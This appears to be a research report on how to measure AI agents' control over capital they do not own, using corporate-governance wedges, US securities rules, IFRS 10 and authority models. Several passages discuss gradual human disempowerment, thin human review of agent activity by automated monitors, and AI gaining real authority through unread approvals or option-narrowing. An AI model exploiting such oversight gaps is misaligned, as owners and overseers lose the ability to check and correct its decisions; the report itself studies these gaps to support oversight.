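# Control rights over capital held by AI agents that own no equity

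## Owning capital and directing it

Capital consists of assets that yield an income or fetch a price, such as shares, bonds, loans and cash in a bank account. Owning such an asset usually brings both cash-flow rights and control rights. A cash-flow right is a claim on the asset's income or residual value, such as a share's claim on dividends. A control right is a power to decide what happens to the asset, whoever receives its income. A shopkeeper who owns the shop outright has both. If a child inherits the shop, the child receives the income and a guardian makes the decisions.

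AI systems now place trades, make payments, recommend share votes, manage cash and help decide on loans, but the capital involved belongs entirely to people. The systems own no shares and have no claim on the profits, though the law might one day give them a different status. Economists have studied the separation of control from ownership for about a century, mostly in companies. The measures they built for shareholders and managers can be extended, with some care, to a controller that owns nothing.

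### One company, two kinds of share

Suppose a company has 100 shares that all earn the same dividend. The founder holds ten shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold the remaining 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 10% of the cash-flow rights but 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. This ten-to-one ratio is the most common voting structure among US companies with two classes of share, according to *One Share, One Vote* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), a survey of research on such arrangements.

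The wedge is the gap between a party's share of control and its share of cash flow. As a difference, the founder's wedge is 52.6 minus 10, or 42.6 percentage points. As a ratio, it is 52.6 divided by 10, or about 5.3. Researchers have used both forms. The difference is convenient because the wedges of all the parties add up to zero. Here the other investors have 90% of the cash flow and 47.4% of the votes, so their wedge is minus 42.6 points.

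Votes are an imperfect measure of control, though. With 53% of them, the founder wins every ordinary ballot, including the election of the board, so one could reasonably put the founder's control at 100% and the wedge at 90 points. That would slightly overstate the founder's control. The economist Gardiner Means (1931) pointed out in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* that some decisions, such as amending the company's charter, may need more than a simple majority, which leaves a majority holder with less control than a sole owner. A wedge figure therefore means little unless readers know whether it treats control as proportional to votes or as complete once someone holds a majority.

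### From dispersed shareholders to controlling families

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle, made the separation of ownership and control famous. Berle and Means wrote that an investor who buys into a modern corporation surrenders wealth to the people in control and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

The evidence came from Means's study of the largest American companies. At the end of 1929, the biggest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an employees' savings association, held 0.34% of the stock. The twenty biggest together held 2.7%, and all the directors combined held at most 0.7%. When the board was elected, a small shareholder could stay away from the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign a proxy, a form handing the vote to a committee. Management appointed the committee,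 whose votes elected the directors, so managers with hardly any shares could choose their own successors.

Means defined control as the actual power to select the board or a majority of it, and sorted the 200 largest non-financial companies by who had that power. Management controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the total wealth of the 200. Groups owning half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies. These figures are rough, because Means lacked reasonably reliable information for just over a third of the companies and described many of the classifications as careful guesses.

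Later work found that the picture fitted the United States and Britain much better than other countries. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, traced the owners of the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. Only 36% of the companies had no shareholder with more than 20% of the votes. Most of the others had a controlling owner, usually a family or the state, who held some of the equity but a larger share of the votes. Peter Munk, the founder of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, owned 7.3% of the capital of a holding company called Horsham but had 79.7% of its votes. Horsham in turn had 16.3% of Barrick. La Porta and colleagues thought it clear that Munk controlled Barrick, but their 20% rule classified the company as having no controlling owner.

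Chains of companies like Munk's are called pyramids. *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002) measures control of a company in a pyramid by the weakest link, the smallest stake in the chain. Suppose a family owns 11% of firm A, which owns 21% of firm B. The family's control of B is the smaller stake, 11%, and its share of B's cash flow is the product of the two, about 2.3%. For 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies, the paper calculates the largest shareholder's wedge, which is control minus cash-flow share, in percentage points. Other researchers count only the last link if the family controls the company in the middle.

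The measured wedge between control and cash-flow rights can depend on the rule used to calculate control. Adams and Ferreira give the example of a family that owns 25% of an intermediate company, which owns all of a second company. The family's share of the second company's cash flow is 25%. Its control is also 25% under the weakest-link rule, so there is no wedge, but 100% under the last-link rule, which gives a wedge of 75 percentage points.

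| Controller | Control share | Cash-flow share | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with ten-vote shares | 52.6% | 10% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| Munk at Horsham (La Porta and colleagues) | 79.7% | 7.3% | 72.4 | 10.9 |
| Family at firm B, weakest link (Claessens and colleagues) | 11% | 2.3% | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Someone who votes 60% of the shares and owns none | 60% | 0% | 60 | undefined |

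### A controller with no stake

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, proved that a controller's stake in a company can be arbitrarily small. If a controller holds half of one company, which holds half of the next, and so on through *n* companies, the controller fully controls the last one but has only a 0.5^*n* share of its cash flow. That share is 12.5% after three companies and less than 0.1% after ten, but it never reaches zero.

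When a party has no cash-flow rights, the wedge can still be measured as a difference, and it equals the party's entire control share. The ratio of control to cash flow is undefined, because it divides by zero. The inverse ratio is zero whether the party directs 1% of an asset or all of it, so it does not measure how much control the party has.

For AI systems that own nothing, the usable measure is the AI-direction wedge, the share of human-owned capital that AI systems direct minus their own cash-flow share, which is zero. Suppose a household has $1 million in savings and lets an AI system trade $300,000 of it without anyone approving the trades. The AI-direction wedge on those savings is 30 percentage points. The household receives all of the income but directs only 70% of the capital, so its own wedge is minus 30 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the AI system has complete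 power over the $300,000, which would be doubtful if it had to follow a detailed list of permitted investments. Adding up different kinds of capital also takes more than subtraction.

People have held this position for a long time. Means described the voting trust, in which shareholders hand their votes to trustees who need not own a single share, and thought that control could conceivably exist with no ownership interest at all. The closest precedent today is the fund manager. The clients of a pension or mutual fund have the right to the cash flows while the fund may vote the shares, and Adams and Ferreira count this among the ways of separating the two. They quote Berle, who was already worried in 1959 that such institutions were completing the divorce of ownership from control. A manager with a free hand also decides what to buy and sell. The likeness is not perfect, because a fund manager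 earns a fee and can put personal savings into the fund. (Proxy advisers, the firms that tell funds how to vote, stand one step further from the money.)

Economists measured the wedge mainly because they expected it to predict bad decisions, and this part of the older research does not carry over so easily. In the model of Bebchuk and colleagues, a controller chooses between two projects, and the one worth less in total brings the controller a larger private benefit, such as a chance of self-dealing. Suppose that extra benefit equals 3% of the worse project's value. A controller with half of the cash flow will choose the better project if it is worth at least 3% more. A controller with a tenth of the cash flow will choose it only if it is worth at least 27% more. As the stake approaches zero, this threshold grows without limit, and the private benefit alone determines the choice.

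The reasoning depends on the controller receiving a private benefit, and it is unclear what would count as one for an AI system. Its training, its instructions and the interests of its deployer (the person or firm that puts it to work and sets its task and limits) may all lead it to act against the owners' wishes, but the size of the wedge between control and ownership doesn't show how far it will do so. For AI systems, the wedge is better treated as a record of who makes the decisions.

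One could also object that an AI system is not a controller at all. Means distinguished ownership (having interests in an enterprise) from control (having the major powers over it) and management (acting with respect to it). An AI system that trades for a firm, and that the firm can replace tomorrow, looks more like management. It controls nothing by the test of who selects the board. But Means also wrote that everyone in a company, from the president to the office boy, has some degree of control over the part of the business entrusted to them, and that he restricted the word to the major powers for convenience. That restriction made sense for finding who ran a railroad, but it would hide most of what AI systems do with money, which is to exercise many limited powers over particular accounts, portfolios and payments. Anyone measuring AI control has to start from those limited powers and decide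 which of them count.

### AI agents and the indicators proposed for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by placing an order or sending a payment. The legal blog Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, similarly describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. Control depends on the ability to act. If a chatbot lists suppliers' prices, the reader still has to make the purchase, but an agent with the goal of keeping a warehouse stocked can compare the suppliers, choose one, order the goods and pay the invoice.

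A central subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is why firms would hand over such choices. The paper argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without machines suddenly seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at managing investments and supply chains and allocating resources. A company that insists on close human oversight would then fall behind competitors that do not. Close supervision may also be impractical because there will be too much work and it will move too fast.

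In the milder of the two economic scenarios, people stay rich through income from capital they own or from government redistribution, while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. These people are much like the shareholders Berle and Means described, who receive a return on their capital but have little say in how it is used, except that the managers are no longer human. The forecast is open to dispute, but the separation of income from decision-making that it describes can in principle be measured now.

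Other studies also record concern about delegation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, lists people "delegating key decisions to AI systems" as a risk. One anonymous respondent imagined people increasingly handing decisions to the same tools from the top two AI companies, which would give those companies more influence. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces a warning from the software company Salesforce that automated emails could go out without a sales manager's review. These statements are evidence of concern, but they include no count of the decisions or the money involved.

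Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking an AI share of GDP alongside labour's share, counted separately from both labour and capital. To capture human control over economic decisions, they suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely heavily on AI and industries that rely on people. The decision and spending indicators come closest to measuring the gap between owning capital and directing it, because they concern who directs money, regardless of who earns it.

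However, the proposal does not define its terms. Suppose a model recommends an outcome on 1,000 loan applications, and a loan officer changes 20 of them and signs all 1,000. AI made none of the decisions if we count signatures, but 980 if we count the recommendations left unchanged, although the officer may have thought hard about many of those and agreed. "Unsupervised" is also vague. If an agent pays any bill under $500 without asking, and an accountant reads the statement at the end of the month, it is unclear whether that spending belongs in the total. The proposal also does not say what makes a decision "major", or whether a merger and a change of supplier should each count as one.

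*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on people and AI in the workplace, found fourteen papers on how organisations divide decision rights between the two, but no validated way to measure that division for a whole firm. Existing instruments measure how much autonomy workers feel they have, or how much a firm has delegated to a technology.

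## How law and accounting define control without ownership

Securities regulators and accountants have had to decide for decades who controls assets that belong to someone else. US securities law has a test for who must report a large shareholding, US rules for investment advisers have one for who may trade a client's money without asking, and international accounting standards have one for which other entities a company must include in its accounts. All three were written for human managers and companies, but each can be applied to an AI agent.

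Suppose an insurance company is the only investor in a fund that holds $100 million of listed shares. Under a contract with an advisory firm, the firm's AI agent decides what to buy and sell and how to vote the shares, without anyone's prior approval. The insurer receives all of the fund's gains and bears all of its losses, after a market-rate fee to the firm, and can end the contract at any time without giving a reason. The AI agent owns nothing and earns nothing. Suppose also that the law could count the agent as a person, which is a separate question.

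### The power to vote or to sell

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed US company's voting shares must report the holding. Congress created this duty in 1968 so that investors would learn when someone was building a position large enough to change who runs a company. The share register often names a bank or broker, so the duty falls on the "beneficial owner". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a beneficial owner in Rule 13d-3 as any person who directly or indirectly has or shares voting power or investment power (*Determination of beneficial owner*, online Code of Federal Regulations). Voting power includes the power to direct how someone else votes, and investment power includes the power to direct someone else to sell. Either can come from a contract, an understanding or a relationship.

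The definition does not mention dividends or price gains. This suits the rule's purpose, because a bidder wins control of a company with votes, whoever collects the dividends. Conversely, an investor can hold a cash-settled derivative, which pays out as a share's price moves but never delivers the share. Exposure to the price is not one of the two powers, but when the SEC (2023) amended the reporting rules, it discussed how such a derivative may still make its holder a beneficial owner.

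SEC staff interpret the reporting rules strictly in their guidance (2017), which they still update. The five business days for filing the fuller of the two report forms run from the trade date, even if legal ownership passes only at settlement, because the buyer can already exercise investment power. A customer must also report if a broker told to buy up to 4.9% of a company mistakenly buys more than 5%, even if the customer refuses to pay for the excess and orders its sale. A client whose AI agent exceeded such a limit would presumably have to report too.

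In the insurer's fund, the AI agent has both voting power and investment power over every share. The insurer is also a beneficial owner, because Rule 13d-3 covers anyone who can acquire either power within 60 days, including by revoking a discretionary account. Both therefore count as beneficial owners of the same $100 million. This double counting is fine when the aim is to find everyone who could act, but it would distort a wedge calculation, in which the parties' shares of control have to add up to 100%.

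The 60-day limit has shaped how funds write their contracts. *Packer v. Raging Capital Management* (2020), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, concerned a rule that makes a beneficial owner of more than 10% of a company hand over any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months. A hedge fund had delegated all trading and voting to its adviser under a contract that either side could end only at the end of a fiscal quarter, with at least 61 days' notice. SEC staff had advised in 2009 that an investor who has delegated all authority and cannot take it back within 60 days need not report the shares.

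A lower court nevertheless ordered the fund to pay about $4.9 million. William Martin, who ran the adviser, also sat on the fund's three-member board and had signed the contract for every party, so the court reasoned that he could change the notice period whenever he liked. The Second Circuit set the judgment aside. The judges wrote that authority to sign a contract does not necessarily include authority to amend it, and sent the case back to establish whether Martin actually controlled the fund. The plaintiff had argued that the other directors were only formally independent. One of them had acknowledged sitting on the boards of about 200 entities and never having met Martin.

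In *Effective Delegation in Advisory Agreements* (2021), Berenblat, Ward and Fleming, who are partners at the law firm that represented the defendants, advise hedge funds to delegate all voting and trading power, to require at least 61 days' notice and to have a board with a majority of independent directors. If the insurer's contract required 61 days' notice, the insurer would no longer be a beneficial owner, even though the same AI agent would still choose the same shares. Any record of AI control should therefore include notice periods, but a one-day difference in notice should not determine who counts as the controller.

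### Advisers that may trade without asking

US investment advisers register and report using Form ADV. According to the SEC's *Glossary of Terms* for the form, a firm has discretionary authority if it can decide which securities to buy and sell for a client or which other advisers to hire for the client. Firms report the assets they manage with and without this authority on separate lines.

The total assets an investment adviser manages help determine who supervises it. Under the instructions to the SEC's *Form ADV*, an adviser with at least $25 million but less than $100 million is "mid-sized" and registers with the SEC only if it meets a further condition, such as not having to register with its home state. Under the same instructions, reproduced by RIA Compliance Consultants (2020), a firm counts only the portfolios, or parts of portfolios, to which it gives "continuous and regular" supervision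 or management. It leaves out any part that another person manages, and it does not subtract debts.

An adviser that only makes recommendations can also count an account, but under stricter conditions, according to the trade publication ThinkAdvisor (2016). It must have a continuing responsibility to recommend particular investments and must arrange the trades that the client accepts.

For the insurer's fund, the firm would enter the $100 million as discretionary. The insurer's right to end the contract makes no difference, because the definition depends on who may trade now. If the insurer had to approve each trade, the firm would enter the money as non-discretionary, even if the insurer's staff approved every recommendation within seconds. The form records who has the authority to decide, but not whether that person thinks about a trade before approving it.

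The definition of discretionary authority also does not include voting. An AI agent that voted the shares but never traded them would have voting power under Rule 13d-3 but no discretionary authority. An agent would have that authority if it only chose which human managers to hire, without selecting any shares itself.

The two kinds of assets are presumably separated because an adviser with discretion can lose or misuse a client's money before the client hears of it, while an adviser without discretion has to ask first. The glossary also defines control over a company by power, which can come from a contract as well as from ownership. The SEC presumes that a person controls a corporation if the person can vote, sell or direct the sale of 25% of a class of its voting shares. It also presumes that a trustee controls a trust. For partnerships, however, the presumption depends on money, either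 a contribution of at least 25% of the capital or a right to that much on dissolution.

Of the three tests, this one comes closest to a record of who directs capital, because firms already report a dollar figure for it every year. But the authority it describes belongs to the firm, so a fund traded by an AI agent would appear on the same line as one traded by the firm's employees.

### Why accountants also require a return

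Under international accounting standards, the AI agent controls nothing. IFRS 10 governs consolidation, the practice of adding another entity's assets and debts to a company's own accounts. In the text that the EU adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012), an investor controls an entity if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It has power, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns.
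- It has exposure, or rights, to variable returns, which can be gains, losses or fees.
- It can use its power to affect the amount of those returns.

The AI agent has no returns, so it fails the second condition and therefore the third. The advisory firm does earn a fee, so whether it has control depends on whether it acts as a principal or as an agent. In accounting, an agent is a party engaged primarily to act for the benefit of others. This report will call such a party a delegate to avoid confusion with AI agents. A delegate does not control the entity it manages, and the party that appointed it must treat the delegated powers as its own.

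Accountants weigh four factors to decide whether a manager is a delegate or a principal: how much authority the manager has, what rights others hold, how the manager is paid, and what other stakes the manager has in the entity. If a single party can remove the manager without cause, and could do so in practice, the manager is a delegate regardless of the other factors. The insurer has such a right, so the firm is a delegate and the insurer controls the fund.

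If there is no such right, the answer depends on the details. The standard works through several invented fund managers:

| Manager's stake | Manager's fee | Investors' right to remove the manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the fund | 1% of assets | None | Delegate |
| 2% of the fund | 1% of assets, 20% of profits above a set level | By majority vote, only for breach of contract | Delegate |
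| 20% of the fund | Same | Same | May control the fund |
| 20% of the fund | Same | Independent board reappoints the manager each year | Delegate |
| 35% of the equity in a mostly debt-funded vehicle | 1% of assets, 10% of profits above a set level | By majority vote of many scattered investors, without cause | Controls the vehicle |

The two managers with 20% stakes earn the same fee and differ only in who can remove them and why. Investors can dismiss one only for breach of contract, a right that merely protects them, whereas an independent board can replace the other for any reason. In the last case, equity made up 10% of the vehicle's assets at the start, so the manager's 35% share of the equity was worth only 3.5% of the assets. The manager still controls the vehicle because the equity takes the first losses and the scattered investors would find it hard to act together.

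A removal right counts only if its holder has the practical ability to use it. The European Commission's text lists possible barriers, including financial penalties, a lack of necessary information and the absence of other managers able to do the work. If the insurer had dismissed its own portfolio managers, and no other firm could run the AI agent's strategy, the insurer might have little practical ability to use its right to end the contract at any time. The agent would still not control the fund under IFRS 10, but the insurer would have lost some of its power to overrule the agent.

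*IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* was a response to companies that kept risky entities out of their accounts. In it, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) describes two older rules that conflicted. One defined control as the power to govern an entity's policies. The other, for special purpose entities, put more weight on risks and rewards, and some companies applied it by checking who bore most of the risk. Sharp numerical limits let companies design entities that fell just outside them. After the financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed how little investors knew about such entities, G20 leaders were among those who asked for a review.

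The board kept both power and returns as requirements for control but set no numerical threshold for either. It required returns because "Control is not a synonym of power". If it were, a hired manager would have to add its clients' assets to its own balance sheet. The board also declined to treat everyone with a legal duty to act for others as a delegate, because almost every asset manager could claim such a duty and many investment vehicles would then appear in nobody's accounts.

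IFRS 10's requirement that a controller be exposed to variable returns is sensible for accounts, which should show who stands to gain or lose. It would defeat the purpose of measuring AI control. AI systems that own nothing and earn nothing could direct every fund in the world, and IFRS 10 would still attribute all of the control to other parties or to no one.

The three tests also respond differently when the terms of the insurer's contract change:

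| Arrangement | Beneficial owner under Rule 13d-3 | Entry on Form ADV | Controller under IFRS 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent trades and votes; insurer can end the contract at any time | AI agent and insurer | $100 million discretionary | Insurer |
| Same, but insurer must give 61 days' notice | AI agent | $100 million discretionary | Insurer |
| AI agent recommends trades; insurer approves them and votes | Insurer | $100 million non-discretionary | Insurer |
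| AI agent votes; insurer trades | AI agent and insurer | None | Insurer |

The IFRS 10 column never changes, so it cannot show decisions moving from people to software. The standard's first condition is still useful on its own because it focuses on decisions that significantly affect returns, not administrative ones. When different parties direct different activities, the party directing those that most affect returns has power. The IASB prescribed no method for identifying these activities and did not expect the problem to arise often. It may be common with AI systems, for instance when software picks the shares and a person decides how much the fund borrows.

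### Entities that run on autopilot

Some of the entities that troubled accountants seemed to have nobody in charge. A bank might set up a company solely to hold a pool of loans, with founding documents that settled almost everything the company would do. The older guidance on special purpose entities, which the IASB quotes, described them as running on "autopilot". Under that guidance, whoever fixed the entity's activities for their own benefit had often exercised control at the start, and that control continued.

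The board later decided that designing an entity is not enough to control it. Several parties usually negotiate the design, and a bank that sells its loans to the entity may have nothing more to do with it. Under IFRS 10, accountants look instead for decisions that the design has left open. One of the standard's examples is an entity that buys unpaid bills, collects the money as it falls due and passes it on to investors. The only real decisions arise when a customer defaults, so the party with the right to manage defaults has power over the entity, even if no customer has ever defaulted. Economists would call this a residual control right, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open.

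The same reasoning helps distinguish a trading program from an AI agent with discretion. Suppose the insurer's fund used a program that held the 500 largest listed companies in proportion to their market value and adjusted the holdings every month. The program would place thousands of orders that nobody approved, but the rule and the market values would leave it nothing to choose. It would only carry out a decision that a person made by adopting the rule, and whoever can change the rule has power over the portfolio today.

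Suppose the insurer replaces the program with an AI agent and tells it to earn the highest return it can without losing more than 15% in a year. The instruction rules out some portfolios but doesn't settle which companies to buy, when to sell them or how much to hold. If the agent sells the insurer's shares in an airline, no person has decided on that sale, either then or earlier.

A trained AI model can settle matters that no person has settled, even if the numbers its developer set in training make it a fixed rule. Its developer therefore differs from the designer of an autopilot entity. The autopilot entities followed contract terms that people had written and could read at the start, and someone who writes "sell if the price falls below $50" has chosen to sell at $49. The developer of a general AI model has made no choice about the airline and probably couldn't predict what the model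 would do with it.

The line is less clear for a rulebook so long that the people who wrote it cannot foresee its results. A rough check is to give the rulebook and the same market data to several competent traders. If they would all place the same orders, the rulebook determines the decision. The more their orders differ, the more discretion the rulebook leaves to whoever carries it out.

Many real arrangements will combine the two. An index program might follow its rule on ordinary days and pass unusual events, such as a takeover bid for one of the companies, to an AI agent. By analogy with the entity that collects unpaid bills, the agent would have power over the portfolio if only those events required decisions that could significantly affect returns. But IFRS 10 assigns power over an entity as a whole. If an agent may decide how to answer a bid for a $200,000 holding, recording that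 $200,000 as under AI direction would be more accurate than recording the full $100 million.

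## When an AI system, and not the person who signs, makes the decision

Suppose the insurer changes its contract so that one of its employees must approve every trade before the AI agent can place it. If the agent proposes 400 trades a day and the employee approves all of them unread, the agent still chooses the portfolio, even though the contract gives that decision to the insurer.

The employee who signs has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but the AI agent has real authority, effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a mathematical model of how one party can have formal authority while another has real authority. They had in mind companies where shareholders have little control over the board, top executives dominate it, and those executives often sign whatever their divisions propose.

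### Why an uninformed superior says yes

The model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and a subordinate, such as a division manager. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. Each project would bring the principal a profit and the subordinate a private benefit, such as a perk or a better career, but the projects all look alike at first. Some would be so bad for one or the other that neither would pick one without knowing more.

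Both then investigate. The principal learns what every project would yield with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. More effort raises these probabilities but costs more. The subordinate recommends a project and the principal, who has formal authority, decides. There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, the principal is informed and picks the most profitable project, whatever the subordinate recommends.
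- With probability (1−E)e, only the subordinate is informed. The subordinate recommends a personal favourite and the principal approves it.
- With probability (1−E)(1−e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

Approving without information is rational here because the two parties' interests overlap. On average, the subordinate's favourite project yields a fraction α of the best possible profit, B. An uninformed principal expects αB from approving and nothing from refusing, so the principal signs. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1−E)e.

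If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, that probability is 0.81. If the principal then takes on more departments and has less time for each, so that E falls to 0.02, the subordinate's real authority rises to about 0.88, although nobody has changed a contract or a job description. If the principal also gave up the right of approval, the subordinate's choice would prevail with probability 0.9, assuming e stayed the same, which is an increase of less than two percentage points.

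| Arrangement | Principal's choice prevails | Subordinate's choice prevails | No project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required, E = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Approval required, E = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| No approval required, E = 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The principal's effort depends on what there is to gain from it, so a more capable subordinate gives the principal less reason to check. An informed principal earns B, while an uninformed one can expect αeB, where e is the probability that the subordinate finds a project. The gain from being informed is therefore (1−αe)B. If the best project is worth $100,000 and α is 0.8, that gain is $60,000 when the subordinate finds a project half of the time, but only $28,000 when the subordinate finds one nine times out of ten.

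Urgency has a similar effect. When a delay costs profit, the principal cuts the investigation short, or doesn't investigate at all if α is high enough. Dividing the profit among several owners can also reduce checking, because each owner gets only part of the benefit and may leave the work to the others.

### A subordinate with nothing to gain

The model fits AI systems badly in one respect. Its subordinate investigates to win approval for a favourite project, and works until the marginal disutility of effort equals (1−E)b, where b is the private benefit. If b is zero, the subordinate makes no effort and learns nothing. An AI system needs no such benefit to analyse 10,000 invoices. The system's e depends on its training, its data and the computing power that the deployer pays for.

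One of Aghion and Tirole's main conclusions therefore doesn't apply here. They found that losing control has a benefit, because subordinates who expect fewer refusals work harder to find good projects. In their model, a firm even does best by keeping its managers somewhat overloaded. But an AI system presumably won't search harder because its reviewer is busy, so the reviewer's inattention saves time but brings no extra initiative.

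The principal's side of the model still applies, since a busy reviewer has the same reasons to sign regardless of what motivates the proposal. The overlap α reflects shared interests when the subordinate is an employee, but for an AI system it reflects how well training and instructions match what the owner wants. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, adds that a company using a commercial model can adjust only part of this match, because the vendor has fixed the rest in training. In the usual theory, by contrast, the principal can redesign the subordinate's incentives and limits.

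Park also points out that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it presents the trade-offs. If software narrows 40 suppliers to three, a manager who studies all three carefully still has no say over the other 37. A record of approvals would still count that manager as well informed.

### Four stages of one decision

It helps to divide a decision into parts. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish four stages:

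- Initiation produces a proposal.
- Ratification selects the proposals that will go ahead.
- Implementation carries them out.
- Monitoring measures how well the decision makers did and rewards them accordingly.

In the insurer's fund, the AI agent might propose selling the airline shares, an employee might approve the sale, the agent might send the order to a broker, and a committee might review the results every quarter. Fama and Jensen call the agent's steps (initiation and implementation) "decision management" and the people's steps (ratification and monitoring) "decision control".

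Fama and Jensen argued that organisations can survive when decision makers bear little of the gain or loss because other people ratify and monitor their decisions. Where the same few people propose, approve and carry out decisions, as in a family firm, they usually own most of the business, and having their own money at stake disciplines them. Neither safeguard applies to an AI system that does all of this without a stake in the business. However, this reasoning, like the older research on the wedge, assumes that decision makers have interests of their own.

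Software can also take over the two control stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a change in the company's programming agent, which used to ask its user for permission before many kinds of action. An automated classifier now allows or blocks these actions by default, and the agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

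AI companies leave even more of the monitoring to automated systems in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reports that people review about 0.0001% of AI agents' activity, or less. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These agents mostly write code and run experiments, so the figure can't be applied to agents that handle money. But it shows that a claim of human oversight may mean little unless it includes how much activity people review.

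Ratification matters most for control over capital. A system that only initiates proposals has little power if someone reads them, and a broker's program that only implements orders has none. When nobody reads the proposals, the system that initiates them in effect ratifies them too.

### Gaps in the instructions

Ratifying one proposal at a time is slow, so owners often give general instructions, and these always leave something out. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) separates the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one. Grossman and Hart treat ownership as holding these residual rights.

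An AI agent works under a mandate, a grant of authority to act for someone within stated limits of purpose, amount and time. Suppose an insurer has an agent decide which listed shares to hold, and one of the companies then asks its shareholders for a loan. The mandate covers only shares, so the insurer decides whether to lend. Residual control rights are the rights to decide what a contract leaves open. The agent has those inside its mandate and the insurer has all those outside it, so a broader mandate moves more of them to the agent.

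Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the power to exclude others from using an asset. They stress that this power and a claim on the asset's profits can be held separately. In their theory, exclusion also gives the owner influence over people, because workers who will need a machine next year have a reason to please whoever controls access to it. The effect on an AI agent is probably cruder. The insurer can stop the agent from trading by cutting off its access to the account, but this gives the agent no reason to trade better.

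Can authority count as control if the owner can withdraw it at any moment? The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that subordinates in a firm always have their decision rights on loan, because the boss can overturn any decision they make. A boss may promise not to interfere, and keeps the promise as long as its future value exceeds the immediate gain from breaking it.

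Managers don't need to promise an AI agent that they won't overrule it, because being overruled won't discourage it. A manager who notices a better option therefore has one less reason to hold back, which makes the agent's authority less secure than a trusted employee's. If revocable authority did not count at all, however, most employees and fund managers would control nothing either, so it is more useful to count the agent's authority for as long as it lasts and to record how easily the owner could end it.

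### Agreement is not influence

An AI system's influence on a person's decisions is the rate at which the person agrees with its recommendations after seeing them, minus the rate at which the person would have made the same choices without seeing them. If a company's treasurer follows 95% of a system's recommendations but would have made the same choice in 93% of cases without them, the system's influence is two percentage points, even though it may appear to be in charge. If the treasurer would have made the same choice in only half of the cases, its influence is 45 points.

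*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers showed the judge the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and withheld it in 943. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was shown and 69.9% of those where it was withheld, so showing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. This is a net figure, so it would not reveal any cases in which seeing the recommendation led the judge to decide against it.

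Such a small effect may be typical of courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on risk scores for defendants and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures that researchers can use when an experiment asks people for an answer both before and after they see an AI system's advice. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopted the system's answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers, people's final answers on one task matched the advice 91% of the time when the advisers agreed with one another, but participants who had started with a different answer switched only 56% of the time. When the advisers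 differed, the figures were 70% and 28%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrests, none in finance. People initially disagreed with the AI system in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. These figures imply that the advice changed about a tenth of all answers, and that roughly three-quarters of final answers agreed with the system.

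Influence is different from real authority. Aghion and Tirole's formula for real authority, (1−E)e, does not contain α, the overlap of interests. If an AI agent always buys the shares its owner would have bought, it has no influence on the portfolio, but the owner has still handed over the choice and will get a different portfolio as soon as their choices differ. Influence is the better measure for a system that advises someone who makes up their own mind, but when a system's choices go ahead without further thought, its authority needs to be recorded.

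### How often people check

How much thought people give an AI system's proposals varies a great deal. The most direct evidence on approving requests without reading them comes from programming. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of its requests for permission but rejected 39% of the longer plans it submitted. The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved them too.

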